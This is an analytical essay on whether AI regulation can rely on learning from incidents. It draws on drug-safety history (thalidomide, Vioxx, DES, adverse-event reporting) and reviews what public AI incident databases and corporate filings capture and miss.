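# Learning from Incidents as a Basis for AI Regulation

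## How safety rules grow out of incidents, and what this assumes

Legislators and agencies wrote many safety rules after a drug injured patients, an aircraft crashed or a factory released poison over a town. Investigators worked out the cause, regulators changed the rules, and later products were safer. Governments now have to decide how far they can rely on the same process for artificial intelligence (AI), software that writes text, recognises faces, drives cars and increasingly carries out whole tasks on its own. Regulators can learn from AI harms if they happen often, in a form that outsiders can recognise, and leave time for repair, but they would learn far less if the harms were rare, hard to attribute or impossible to undo.

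### Incidents, near misses and the timing of rules

An incident is an event in which a product or system causes harm (an accident) or nearly does (a near miss). In a near miss, harm is avoided through luck or because a safeguard held. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) also uses "incident" for both, because similar failures precede accidents and near misses, and which of the two occurs depends only on whether a working defence is present. A near miss can therefore provide much of the same information as an accident without the injuries.

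Other definitions treat harm differently. In aviation, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but it is an "accident" if it burns someone. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Laws tend to be narrower still. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. These differences matter because a definition determines which events anyone has to record.

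Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, such as a requirement for approval before sale. Ex post regulation responds after harm occurs, through liability, recalls, or new rules. The same rule can be both, because a rule adopted after an accident comes too late for that accident's victims but protects people who buy later models.

### The learning loop

The path from a harm to a safer practice has six steps. For example, a company might make an electric kettle with the handle glued on instead of screwed on.

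1. Notice. The handle comes away as a man is pouring, he scalds his hand, and he realises that the kettle broke rather than that he dropped it.
2. Report. He tells a consumer agency. So do other owners, and the cases reach a desk where somebody can look at them together.
3. Investigate. An engineer collects the broken kettles, takes them apart and finds that the glue has gone soft.
4. Infer. The engineer still has to show that soft glue caused the failures and is not merely something that old kettles have in common. She boils new kettles several hundred times until their handles loosen, and checks that an otherwise identical model with screws survives.
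5. Correct. The maker stops selling the kettle, recalls those already in people's kitchens and fits screws.
6. Make a general rule. The regulator requires every kettle, from any maker, to pass a test of several thousand boilings before it goes on sale.

With the sixth step, one firm's mistake starts to protect people from the mistakes of other firms, including future ones. The engineer could have learned just as much if the handle had come off an empty kettle, provided that the owner told someone.

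When one step is done badly, the steps that depend on it suffer too. Drupsteen and colleagues studied how single organisations learn from incidents, and divided the process into eleven steps in four stages: investigating, planning a response, intervening, and evaluating the result. Because each stage needs what the previous one produced, they calculated an organisation's "learning potential" by multiplying together the proportions of successive stages that it performed correctly. The same arithmetic can be applied to the six steps above, using invented figures. If each step succeeds for 90% of harms, the whole loop succeeds for about 53% (0.9⁶). If each step succeeds for 80%, the loop succeeds for about 26%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they often are not, since a secretive firm will probably obstruct both reporting and investigation.

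Their survey of Dutch safety professionals found that organisations lost learning potential especially at evaluation, when they check whether the remedy worked. For the kettle, evaluation means returning to the first step and seeing whether the scalds stop. A regulator also needs more from the loop than one company's safety department does. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) distinguishes learning within an organisation from learning across organisations and from learning by society as a whole, which takes the form of regulations and standards such as the general rule.

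### The historical pattern

*Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) describes the history of high-tech regulation as "a path studded with incidents". Lupo reviewed the literature and found that regulation followed incidents in motor vehicles, aviation, chemicals and offshore oil.

Two of these cases led to general rules. In 1976 an accident at a small chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, exposed local people to a toxic dioxin at the highest levels known in any residential population. The disaster was decisive in prompting a European directive on industries that use large quantities of dangerous substances. In 1988 a leak at a pump on Piper Alpha, a British oil platform, led to an explosion and a fire that killed 167 people. The shifts had failed to communicate, and other installations kept feeding oil and gas through the platform while it burned. Britain then moved responsibility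 for offshore safety from its Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, so that no single body had to weigh safety against production. It also required every offshore facility, including those that had never had a leak, to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, based on risk analysis, that the facility is safe.

Lupo gives two reasons why accidents reveal what earlier study did not. Some technologies are too complex for anyone to find all their weak points in advance, and firms protect their designs with trade secrets, so outsiders may learn how a product works only when an accident forces disclosure. Both reasons apply to AI. Lupo thinks it plausible that the link between incidents and regulation will hold there too, and recommends flexible laws that change as incident data come in. Of the 108 early AI ethics documents Lupo examined, only three mentioned investigating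 incidents, and none specified who should collect and analyse the data.

This history is good evidence that accidents can lead to rules, but weaker evidence of how reliably they do, because it includes only cases in which a rule followed. Lupo does not count the accidents that changed nothing, or estimate how much of the later improvement in safety came from regulation and how much from engineering that firms would have adopted anyway.

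### What the loop needs

Whether the loop can run for a given harm depends mainly on its frequency, its legibility and its correctability.

Frequency is how often a kind of harm occurs, and so how much evidence builds up before the technology changes. The amount of evidence also depends on how long the technology stays the same. A defect that scalds ten people a year, in a kettle sold unchanged for ten years, produces a hundred cases. An AI model that harms people at the same rate, but that its developer replaces after six months, produces five, and its successor may fail in a different way. Frequency supports the fourth step, inference, because an engineer with only one broken kettle may be unable to tell whether it broke because of bad glue or by chance.

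Legibility is how easily people outside the firm responsible can notice a harm and trace it to its cause. It supports the first three steps (noticing, reporting and investigating). A scald is highly legible. But suppose an AI system for screening job applications wrongly marks down older candidates. Each rejection looks like any other, so only someone with access to all the decisions could see the pattern. Sometimes nobody has all the relevant information. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) considers a developer who can see that a model has helped a user towards a weapon but cannot see what the user does next. The people who deal with the damage may know nothing about the model.

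Correctability is whether anyone can remove the cause of a harm, and stop or repair the damage, once they understand the harm. It supports the fifth step, and in extreme cases the sixth as well, since a general rule helps only if there is a next time. A company can switch off a faulty model on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Even when the cause can be removed, some damage, such as a death, cannot be repaired.

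*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a small economic model to show how much can depend on this last property. In each of two periods, a planner decides how widely society should adopt AI. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit. With probability μ, AI also causes harm d per unit, where d is larger than b. The planner can learn whether AI is harmful only from its use. If it is harmful, the chance that the harm appears in the first period equals the share of AI that society has adopted, so full adoption would reveal for certain whether AI is harmful.

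If adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt fully, watch, and withdraw the technology if harm appears. The expected value is b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight on the second period. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the expression for the value gives a plus.) If the benefit is 1, the damage 4 and δ 0.9, full adoption has a positive expected value up to a 39% probability of harm. If society cannot reverse adoption, the expected value is (1 + δ)(b − μd), which is positive only when μ is below b/d, or 25%, so in this example being able to stop raises the acceptable probability of harm by about 14 percentage points.

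The model also depends on the other two properties. When no harm appears, the planner grows more confident that AI is safe, an assumption that Gans sums up as "no news is good news". The absence of observed harm is reassuring only to the extent that people would have noticed harm if it had occurred. Gans also considers the case where laboratory tests can reveal a harm without any adoption. In that case, learning gives the planner no reason to speed up adoption.

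### The argument from incidents and the counter-argument

The argument for basing AI regulation on incidents has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Other dangerous technologies became safe this way: drugs after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and aircraft and cars after many crashes.
2. AI harms will be frequent, legible and correctable enough for the same loop to work.
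3. Regulators who act earlier act in ignorance, because they do not yet know which harms will occur or which remedies will help.
4. National regulators should therefore adjust their rules as evidence comes in.

The first premise is a claim about history, and the second is a forecast needed to apply the lesson from aircraft to AI. The third is one half of an old dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 and Chesterman (2026) restates in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. Early action is easy but uncertain, while delay makes the risks clearer but harder to deal with. Anyone who accepts the argument from incidents chooses to wait, relying on the second premise for the assumption that the added difficulty will be small. The conclusion still allows some ex ante rules, such as a duty to report incidents, which has to be in force before an incident happens.

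Critics of this approach start from the conditions under which the loop works.

1. The learning loop makes a technology safer only where its harms are frequent, legible and correctable enough.
2. Some AI harms may be rare, ambiguous or irreversible.
3. For those harms the loop fails, because there are too few cases to learn from, or no cause that investigators can establish, or nothing left to correct.
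4. Protection against them must therefore come from rules that are in force before the first serious case.

Because the second premise is qualified by "may", its importance depends on how likely such harms are and how bad they would be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider the extreme case. They expect the hardest problems of controlling AI to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Less severe harms can also keep the loop from working. Biased screening of job applicants, for example, might be common and easy to fix, yet continue for years because nobody outside the firm could see it.

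A person could accept both arguments, each for a different class of harm. They would then disagree with others only about which AI harms belong to each class, and whether regulators can classify a new harm in advance. Near misses complicate this division, because regulators might learn about a rare disaster from common minor failures that share its causes. If the disaster has different causes, a long record of minor failures could even mislead them. The critics still have to answer the point about ignorance, since somebody must write the early rules without having seen the harm.

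### National rules and international agreements

The dispute affects the choice between national rules revised step by step and binding international rules agreed in advance. If the loop works for AI, there is a good case for leaving regulation to individual countries, because each can try a rule, watch the results, copy what worked elsewhere and fix its mistakes. An early treaty would commit many governments to provisions they wrote when they knew least, and they would have to agree again to change it. But if some harms are irreversible and cross borders, a country that regulates carefully at home is still exposed to a failure abroad, and an agreement reached after that failure comes too late. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to be bound by a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimated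 in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement made in advance can still leave room for learning. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations but let the parties change that limit later.

Governments have seldom built strong international institutions before a disaster. Chesterman argues that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis", pointing to the League of Nations and the United Nations, each of which followed a world war. He allows for exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, where states acted quickly. International rules on AI remain overwhelmingly non-binding. The first binding treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, exempts most private-sector activities and national security uses. *Global AI Regulation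 at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) concludes that these exemptions will probably limit the treaty's effect.

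## Recognising a harm and tracing it to its cause: thalidomide and drug safety

Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children. The harm was about as easy to recognise as a drug injury can be, yet the drug was not withdrawn in West Germany until almost five years after the first affected child was born. The case shows how slow learning from incidents can be, even under favourable conditions.

### A sedative for pregnant women

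The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon also prescribed it for morning sickness. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* traces leaflets recommending it to pregnant women back to 1956. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that firms sold the drug in 46 countries, advertised it as completely safe and gave doctors free samples for patients with morning sickness.

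Nobody had to prove that the advertisements were true. West Germany had no effective drug law. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* adds that little information about side effects circulated and that scientists and clinicians communicated poorly. Laboratory animals had survived very large doses, but they absorbed the drug badly. Mice, traditionally used for such tests, later proved less sensitive to it than rabbits or monkeys.

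Women who took the drug early in pregnancy often felt nothing worse than drowsiness. Many of their children had phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are absent or very short and the hand or foot grows close to the body. Others had amelia (no limb at all), no ears, or malformed hearts and kidneys. Vargesson estimates that up to 40% of severely affected infants died. About 5,000 of the children were West German. The worldwide figure of 10,000 excludes miscarriages and stillbirths, which nobody could count.

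### How Lenz and McBride found the cause

The first child with thalidomide damage was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug went on general sale. As more affected children were born, doctors could see that something was wrong, but most saw only a few cases, and no office collected reports of them. People suggested that the cause was a genetic condition, pollution or radiation, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biography of the American heart specialist who later investigated the outbreak.

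The outbreak stood out because these defects are so rare. *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland* cites international rates, from years after the disaster, of 0.62 cases of phocomelia and 1.41 of amelia per 100,000 births, or about one birth in 50,000 for the two combined. The Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz gave reporters the same figure for the years before the drug, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Every 200th German Baby* (1962). One hospital delivered over 20,000 babies between 1951 and 1960 without a single case of phocomelia, then saw four within a few months of 1961. At the background rate, a hospital with 2,000 births a year would average one case of either defect every 25 years, and the probability of four or more in one year would be about one in ten million.

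Two doctors made the connection independently. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride had prescribed thalidomide freely, and by the middle of 1961 he suspected it after seeing three malformed babies at his hospital. His letter in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, was not published until 16 December. It reported severe malformations in the babies of about one in five women who had taken the drug in early pregnancy, according to Jan Vandenbroucke in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect*. Lenz came to suspect thalidomide after meeting a mother whose hands and feet had tingled and weakened while she was taking it. In a 1992 lecture, partly reproduced in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, he dated his first suspicion to 11 November 1961. Five days later he telephoned Grünenthal. The company argued with him, health officials and other experts for ten more days,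 then withdrew the drug, largely because of press reports. Sales continued for several months in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan.

The evidence that followed was strong because it was of several kinds. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new defects in 0.17% of Hamburg newborns, roughly 85 times the background rate, though the comparison is inexact because their count also includes children whose only defect was missing ears. Other malformations had not become more common, so doctors were probably not just recording defects more carefully. Most of the mothers had taken thalidomide, in 41 of 46 cases of phocomelia or amelia according to teaching notes from the University of Pittsburgh. That proportion would be weak evidence if nine in ten of all pregnant women had taken the drug, and mothers who had read the news might also have remembered taking it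 better than others did.

The timing of the doses is stronger evidence that the drug caused the defects. In a 1965 study, which Newman (2014) translated in *English translations of 3 early German papers*, Edelgard Nowack examined 945 case records and kept the 82 with sufficiently exact dates. The kind of defect depended on when the mother took the drug. Almost all the mothers of children without ears had taken it between days 34 and 38 after their last period, those of children without arms between days 38 and 43, and those of children without legs between days 41 and 45. Faulty memories are very unlikely to have produced such an orderly sequence. The outbreak also ended once the drug was off the market.

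### Why Frances Kelsey held the drug back

Americans escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly found the application to sell thalidomide inadequate. She could do so under a law Congress passed in 1938, after a poisonous medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The law required firms to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days if the FDA did not object.

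The drug company Merrell submitted the application in September 1960. Kelsey recalled in an interview for the FDA that her supervisors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. The file held reports from about 30 doctors, many of which were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. A chemist and a pharmacologist also found gaps, and Merrell had to resubmit. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. European firms already knew of this nerve damage. Kelsey and her colleagues reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult, many months of it might injure a fetus, and they asked for evidence about its effects in pregnancy.

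Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do another study, though it offered to print a warning. Its representative, Joseph Murray, argued that any problem would already be known because so many people had used the drug. By then doctors in Europe had seen a sharp rise in deformities without connecting it to thalidomide. Murray was relying on the assumption in Gans's model that no news is good news, which failed because doctors had noticed the harm but not its cause.

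Kelsey did not foresee that thalidomide would cause missing limbs. By her own account, the objections were largely theoretical and rested on the lack of proof that the drug was safe. She still prevented most of the harm, because the law let her insist that the company supply the evidence. This weakens the claim that regulators who act early can achieve little because they don't know what harms are coming. However, her best clue came from European patients whose nerves the drug had already damaged, so she did rely partly on incidents. A reviewer who holds back every poorly documented drug will also delay some good ones.

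The drug entered the country even without approval. Merrell had distributed it to more than 1,000 American doctors in what it called clinical trials. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* puts the amount at millions of pills. The FDA had believed that 30 or 40 doctors had it. The company had told some doctors that approval was near and that they need not bother much with records. When inspectors visited all the doctors in 1962, the agency found about 17 affected children in the United States, though Kelsey never claimed that this was the full number. Roughly half of the children's mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

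### From one drug to a rule for all drugs

Congress had been fighting over drug regulation for five or six years when news of the narrow escape ended the dispute almost at once. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments passed unanimously in October 1962. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, an FDA account, the central change was that a firm now needed the FDA's approval before it could sell a drug. Previously, it could start selling if the agency did nothing for 60 days.

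The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* gave the government 180 days to approve an application or offer the firm a hearing. The government had to refuse approval if the tests failed to show that the drug was safe. Firms also had to show that the drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The law allowed regulators to demand animal test results before anyone tried a drug on people, and it required researchers to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions. After approval, firms had to keep records of experience with the drug and report them as the government directed. If that experience showed the drug to be unsafe, the government had to withdraw approval.

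This response to a past harm produced a rule that applied to every later drug before its first sale, including drugs whose dangers had nothing to do with pregnancy. The history of drugs is therefore a poor argument for waiting until each harm occurs, and people who want AI models approved before release can cite it too. Congress also went further than the incident required by demanding proof of effectiveness. That demand alone would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

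Other governments drew similar conclusions. In 1965 the European Economic Community adopted a directive requiring firms to get authorisation from a member state before selling a medicine. But the approval process cannot detect every danger. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including anyone who has it. Regulators therefore also built systems to identify harm after medicines went on sale.

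### What a pile of reports can reveal

Britain introduced the Yellow Card scheme in 1964. A doctor who suspected that a drug had harmed a patient filled in a yellow card and posted it to the national drug safety committee. The doctor did not need proof, which a single doctor rarely has. In 1968 the World Health Organization began pooling such reports from ten countries, so that a few cases in each could together reveal a pattern. More than 150 countries now take part.

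Analysts search these collections for drugs that attract an unusual share of reports about one reaction. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose that a database contains these reports:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug under study | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 20/1,000, or 2%, of the reports for the drug under study, and 200/100,000, or 0.2%, of those for all other drugs. The ratio of these proportions is 10. If the drug had the same proportion as the others, analysts would expect about two reports of liver failure instead of 20. By a widely used rule of thumb, a combination of a drug and a reaction is worth investigating if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared value is at least 4, which suggests that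 chance is an unlikely explanation.

A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, because both halves of the calculation count reports, and most harms are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, the 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. Under-reporting cancels out of the ratio if it is equal for all drugs and reactions, but doctors report more readily when a drug is new, when a reaction is strange or when newspapers have just written about it.

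The database also does not record how many people took the drug, so it cannot be used to calculate the rate of harm. If 10,000 people took it, 330 cases of liver failure would be a disaster (3.3%), but if ten million did, the rate would be about one in 30,000, possibly no more than would have occurred without the drug.

Reports about other reactions can hide a real danger. If the drug in the table also caused nausea and doctors sent in 9,000 reports of it, liver failure would make up only 20 of the drug's 10,000 reports, or 0.2%. The ratio would drop to 1, from 10, even though the drug was no safer for the liver. Analysts therefore use the ratio to decide what to investigate, and need other evidence to establish the cause.

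Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a similar reporting system for AI, arguing that many of AI's risks appear only in use. They would require reports of a narrow class of severe events, partly because voluntary systems miss so much, and leave other reports voluntary. Compulsory reporting would help with under-reporting by developers, but calculating the rate of harm would still depend on developers disclosing how many people used a system and for what.

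### Vioxx: more of a common illness

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), which the American company Merck sold from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, among whom heart attacks are common anyway. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient had a heart attack would have had little reason to suspect the painkiller, let alone report it.

An early warning came from the VIGOR trial, in which about 8,000 patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck explained the difference by saying that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group.

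A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The risk on Vioxx, adjusted for time in the trial, was 1.92 times the risk on placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after more than five years on the market. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even the lower figure is several times the number of children known to have been injured by thalidomide.

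The harm from Vioxx was large but hard to see because roughly half of the clots among its users would have happened without it, and examining a patient could not show whether the drug had caused that patient's clot. When a product multiplies a risk by R, the share of cases among its users that would not otherwise have occurred is about (R − 1)/R. For Vioxx this is 0.92/1.92, or 48%. For the limb defects in Hamburg, with R at about 85, the share is 99%, so a doctor who blamed thalidomide for a particular child's injury would almost always have been right.

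Where individual cases are uninformative, investigators have to compare groups, and the groups may need to be very large. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the average of the two risks and δ is the difference between them. The 16 is a rounded figure that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose that a product raises the risk of a heart attack from 1.0% to 1.2%. Then p is 0.011, δ is 0.002, and n is 16 × 0.011 × 0.989/0.000004, or about 44,000 people per group. If ten million people used the product, this barely visible increase would mean 20,000 extra heart attacks.

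By the same formula, detecting a difference like the one in APPROVe takes about 1,750 people per group. The trial had about 1,300 per group, so it could well have missed the danger. For thalidomide, about 36 women per group would be enough if one in five exposed pregnancies led to malformations and almost no unexposed ones did, though the formula is only rough for such small numbers.

### DES: a harm in the next generation

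From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. It caused a rare vaginal cancer, clear cell adenocarcinoma, in about one in 1,000 of the daughters born from those pregnancies, typically in their teens or early twenties.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, three Boston doctors, compared eight young women who had vaginal cancer with 32 who did not. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, and none of the other 32 mothers had. Vandenbroucke relates that a patient's mother gave them the idea of asking about the drug. This kind of cancer was so unusual in young women that the doctors could identify the cause from eight cases, much as McBride had needed only a few babies.

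But the discovery came some two decades after the patients' exposure, and doctors had kept prescribing the drug in the meantime. By 1971 several million American mothers and children had been exposed. No reporting scheme could have shortened the wait by much, because there was no cancer to report. A rule against prescribing ineffective drugs might have helped. By 1953 a placebo-controlled trial of about 1,600 women in Chicago had found that DES did not prevent miscarriage. If doctors had stopped using it for that reason, they would have spared later daughters the cancer without knowing that the drug caused it.

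### What makes a harm legible

How easily a harm can be traced to its cause depends less on the number of victims than on how large the increase is compared with the number of similar cases that would occur anyway. If an injury almost never happens without the product, a handful of cases is enough to implicate it. An increase in something common, such as heart attacks, lost jobs or the suicides that some families attribute to chatbots, goes unnoticed among cases with other causes unless somebody compares large groups.

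A harm is easier to trace to its cause when it soon follows the exposure, because the victim still remembers the exposure and the product is still on sale. Consistent timing also helps, as in Nowack's table of days. Every thalidomide tablet contained the same drug, so a case in Sydney was evidence about a case in Hamburg. When software responds differently to each user, it is less clear which cases share a cause.

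Investigators must also know who used the product and who did not. Kelsey told the FDA's interviewer about a German researcher, H. Weicker, who had an early hunch about thalidomide and wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they too were seeing more deformed babies. Only one centre, in Cincinnati, was. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he concluded that it could not be the cause. The drug had never gone on sale there, but Merrell, which was based in Cincinnati, was giving it to doctors. With accurate information about exposure, the same replies would have suggested that the drug was the cause. When almost everyone uses a product, even accurate information about exposure may not help much, because there are few non-users to compare with.

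Finally, outsiders need access to the evidence. Grünenthal denied for years that thalidomide caused malformations, but Lenz could investigate without its cooperation by examining the children, asking their mothers what they had taken and checking the prescriptions. If the only record of a product's effects on its users is on the manufacturer's computers, outsiders may be unable to investigate unless the manufacturer cooperates.

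## What the record of AI incidents contains and what it misses

Most public knowledge of AI harms comes from three databases that depend mainly on the news. No country has a Yellow Card scheme for AI, through which people routinely report suspected harms of every kind. The databases therefore miss harms that nobody noticed, that no journalist covered or that a company kept to itself.

### Three databases

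McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 because companies kept repeating mistakes that nobody had recorded. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. In one recent entry, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert nearly led to the wrong treatment for a dialysis patient, but a clinician stepped in. The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It recorded fewer than 100 in every year before 2022.

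Software does most of the selecting for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and everything else. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. On 5 December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, roughly 390 more than two weeks earlier.

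The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on it when it held 1,478 entries. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which covers a "sudden" event "that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. This excludes harms that build up slowly or stay secret, however serious they are.

### Why more entries need not mean more harm

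*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incident count depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how often somebody records the harm. The AIID's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If use doubled over that period and the recorded share of harms stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If the recorded share also halved, harm per use rose by 55%. Estimating harm per use requires a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or automated decisions, and for most kinds of harm nobody publishes one.

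The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* offers a partial substitute for a rate of incidents per use. It tracks incidents as a share of all news about AI, and that share has fallen. This corrects for the general growth of press interest in AI, but it doesn't account for how much AI is used. A month with many stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the figure even if AI had become no safer.

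Press attention can distort the trend in recorded incidents in either direction. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but once a technology is routine, the press may stop covering individual failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on where editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 entries that the AIID added between February and April 2026, while Atherton was searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. The entries include fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria, several from 2024. Late additions like these change the totals for past years and suggest how much the AIID, which leans towards English-language media, had been missing.

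It is also unclear what should count as one incident. AIID editors link reports to incidents by hand, and Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* that this can produce inconsistencies. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article, such as one about a lawsuit, is likely to become a separate event. To clean up the combined record, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used a language model to check whether each OECD entry described actual harm that AI had contributed to, then merged duplicates across the three databases. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD.

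The OECD's total is larger partly because its hazard category is broad. In November 2026 the category included US export controls on AI chips, a protest at the stock-market flotation of the AI company Anthropic, and a dispute over whether SpaceX could send into orbit chips that were collateral for its debts. The OECD also changed its sorting method in November 2024, when it replaced older software with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match.

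Researchers also disagree about how to classify the same event. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. They can also disagree about who is responsible. In one case, hackers exploited a Meta AI system, and the AIID listed both the hackers and Meta as "deployers". Allmendinger and colleagues identified deployers by the definition in the EU's AI Act, which distinguishes them from a system's providers, rather than by the databases' labels.

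Slow harms are the largest known gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that the records over-represent sudden, alarming events that attract lawyers. Growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report. Every account in the sample came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child.

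### What researchers can learn from news reports

News reports seldom explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The AIID attributed the failure to "distributional bias", but an engineer could not tell from this label what to change. The developer has the detailed records, so the databases help much more with noticing and reporting incidents, the first two steps of the learning loop, than with investigating them.

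Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept this criticism and instead use the AIID to study how companies and lawmakers behave after a harm. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, with 4,743 reports. They classified all the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. They then read the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a public response from a developer, deployer or other party.

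Richards and colleagues did not find that companies answered for a harm more often when everyone knew who was responsible. Large technology companies that had both built and operated a system often gave few formal responses or none. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices) produced the strongest demands for legislation, although their makers were usually unknown. Tentative evidence also suggested that organisations received fuller responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. There were only 48 cases, and tagging began in 2023, so these are patterns worth checking rather than measured rates. They still suggest that identifying the responsible company does not by itself make it act.

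Richards and colleagues also describe an exception to the lack of technical detail. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, a researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from public documents. This was possible because official investigators had published their findings.

### What companies disclose and what they notice

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether companies' own disclosures might make up for how much journalists miss. They used the reports that companies listed on American stock exchanges must file for investors. From the 1,597 records in the AIID on 27 July 2026, they kept the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 onwards. They could match 307 of these to 21 US companies, and searched each company's main filings for the 12 months after the incident.

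Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation, so at most seven were disclosed. In 278 cases the filings contained only general warnings about a similar technology or harm, and in 22 they contained nothing relevant. The disclosed incidents mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI was among the seven.

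The result is fairly robust, because Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that their searches had missed. But it does not show that companies broke the law, since they only have to tell investors what is financially important, and wrongly rejecting a job applicant rarely is. The sample also includes only harms that the press had already reported.

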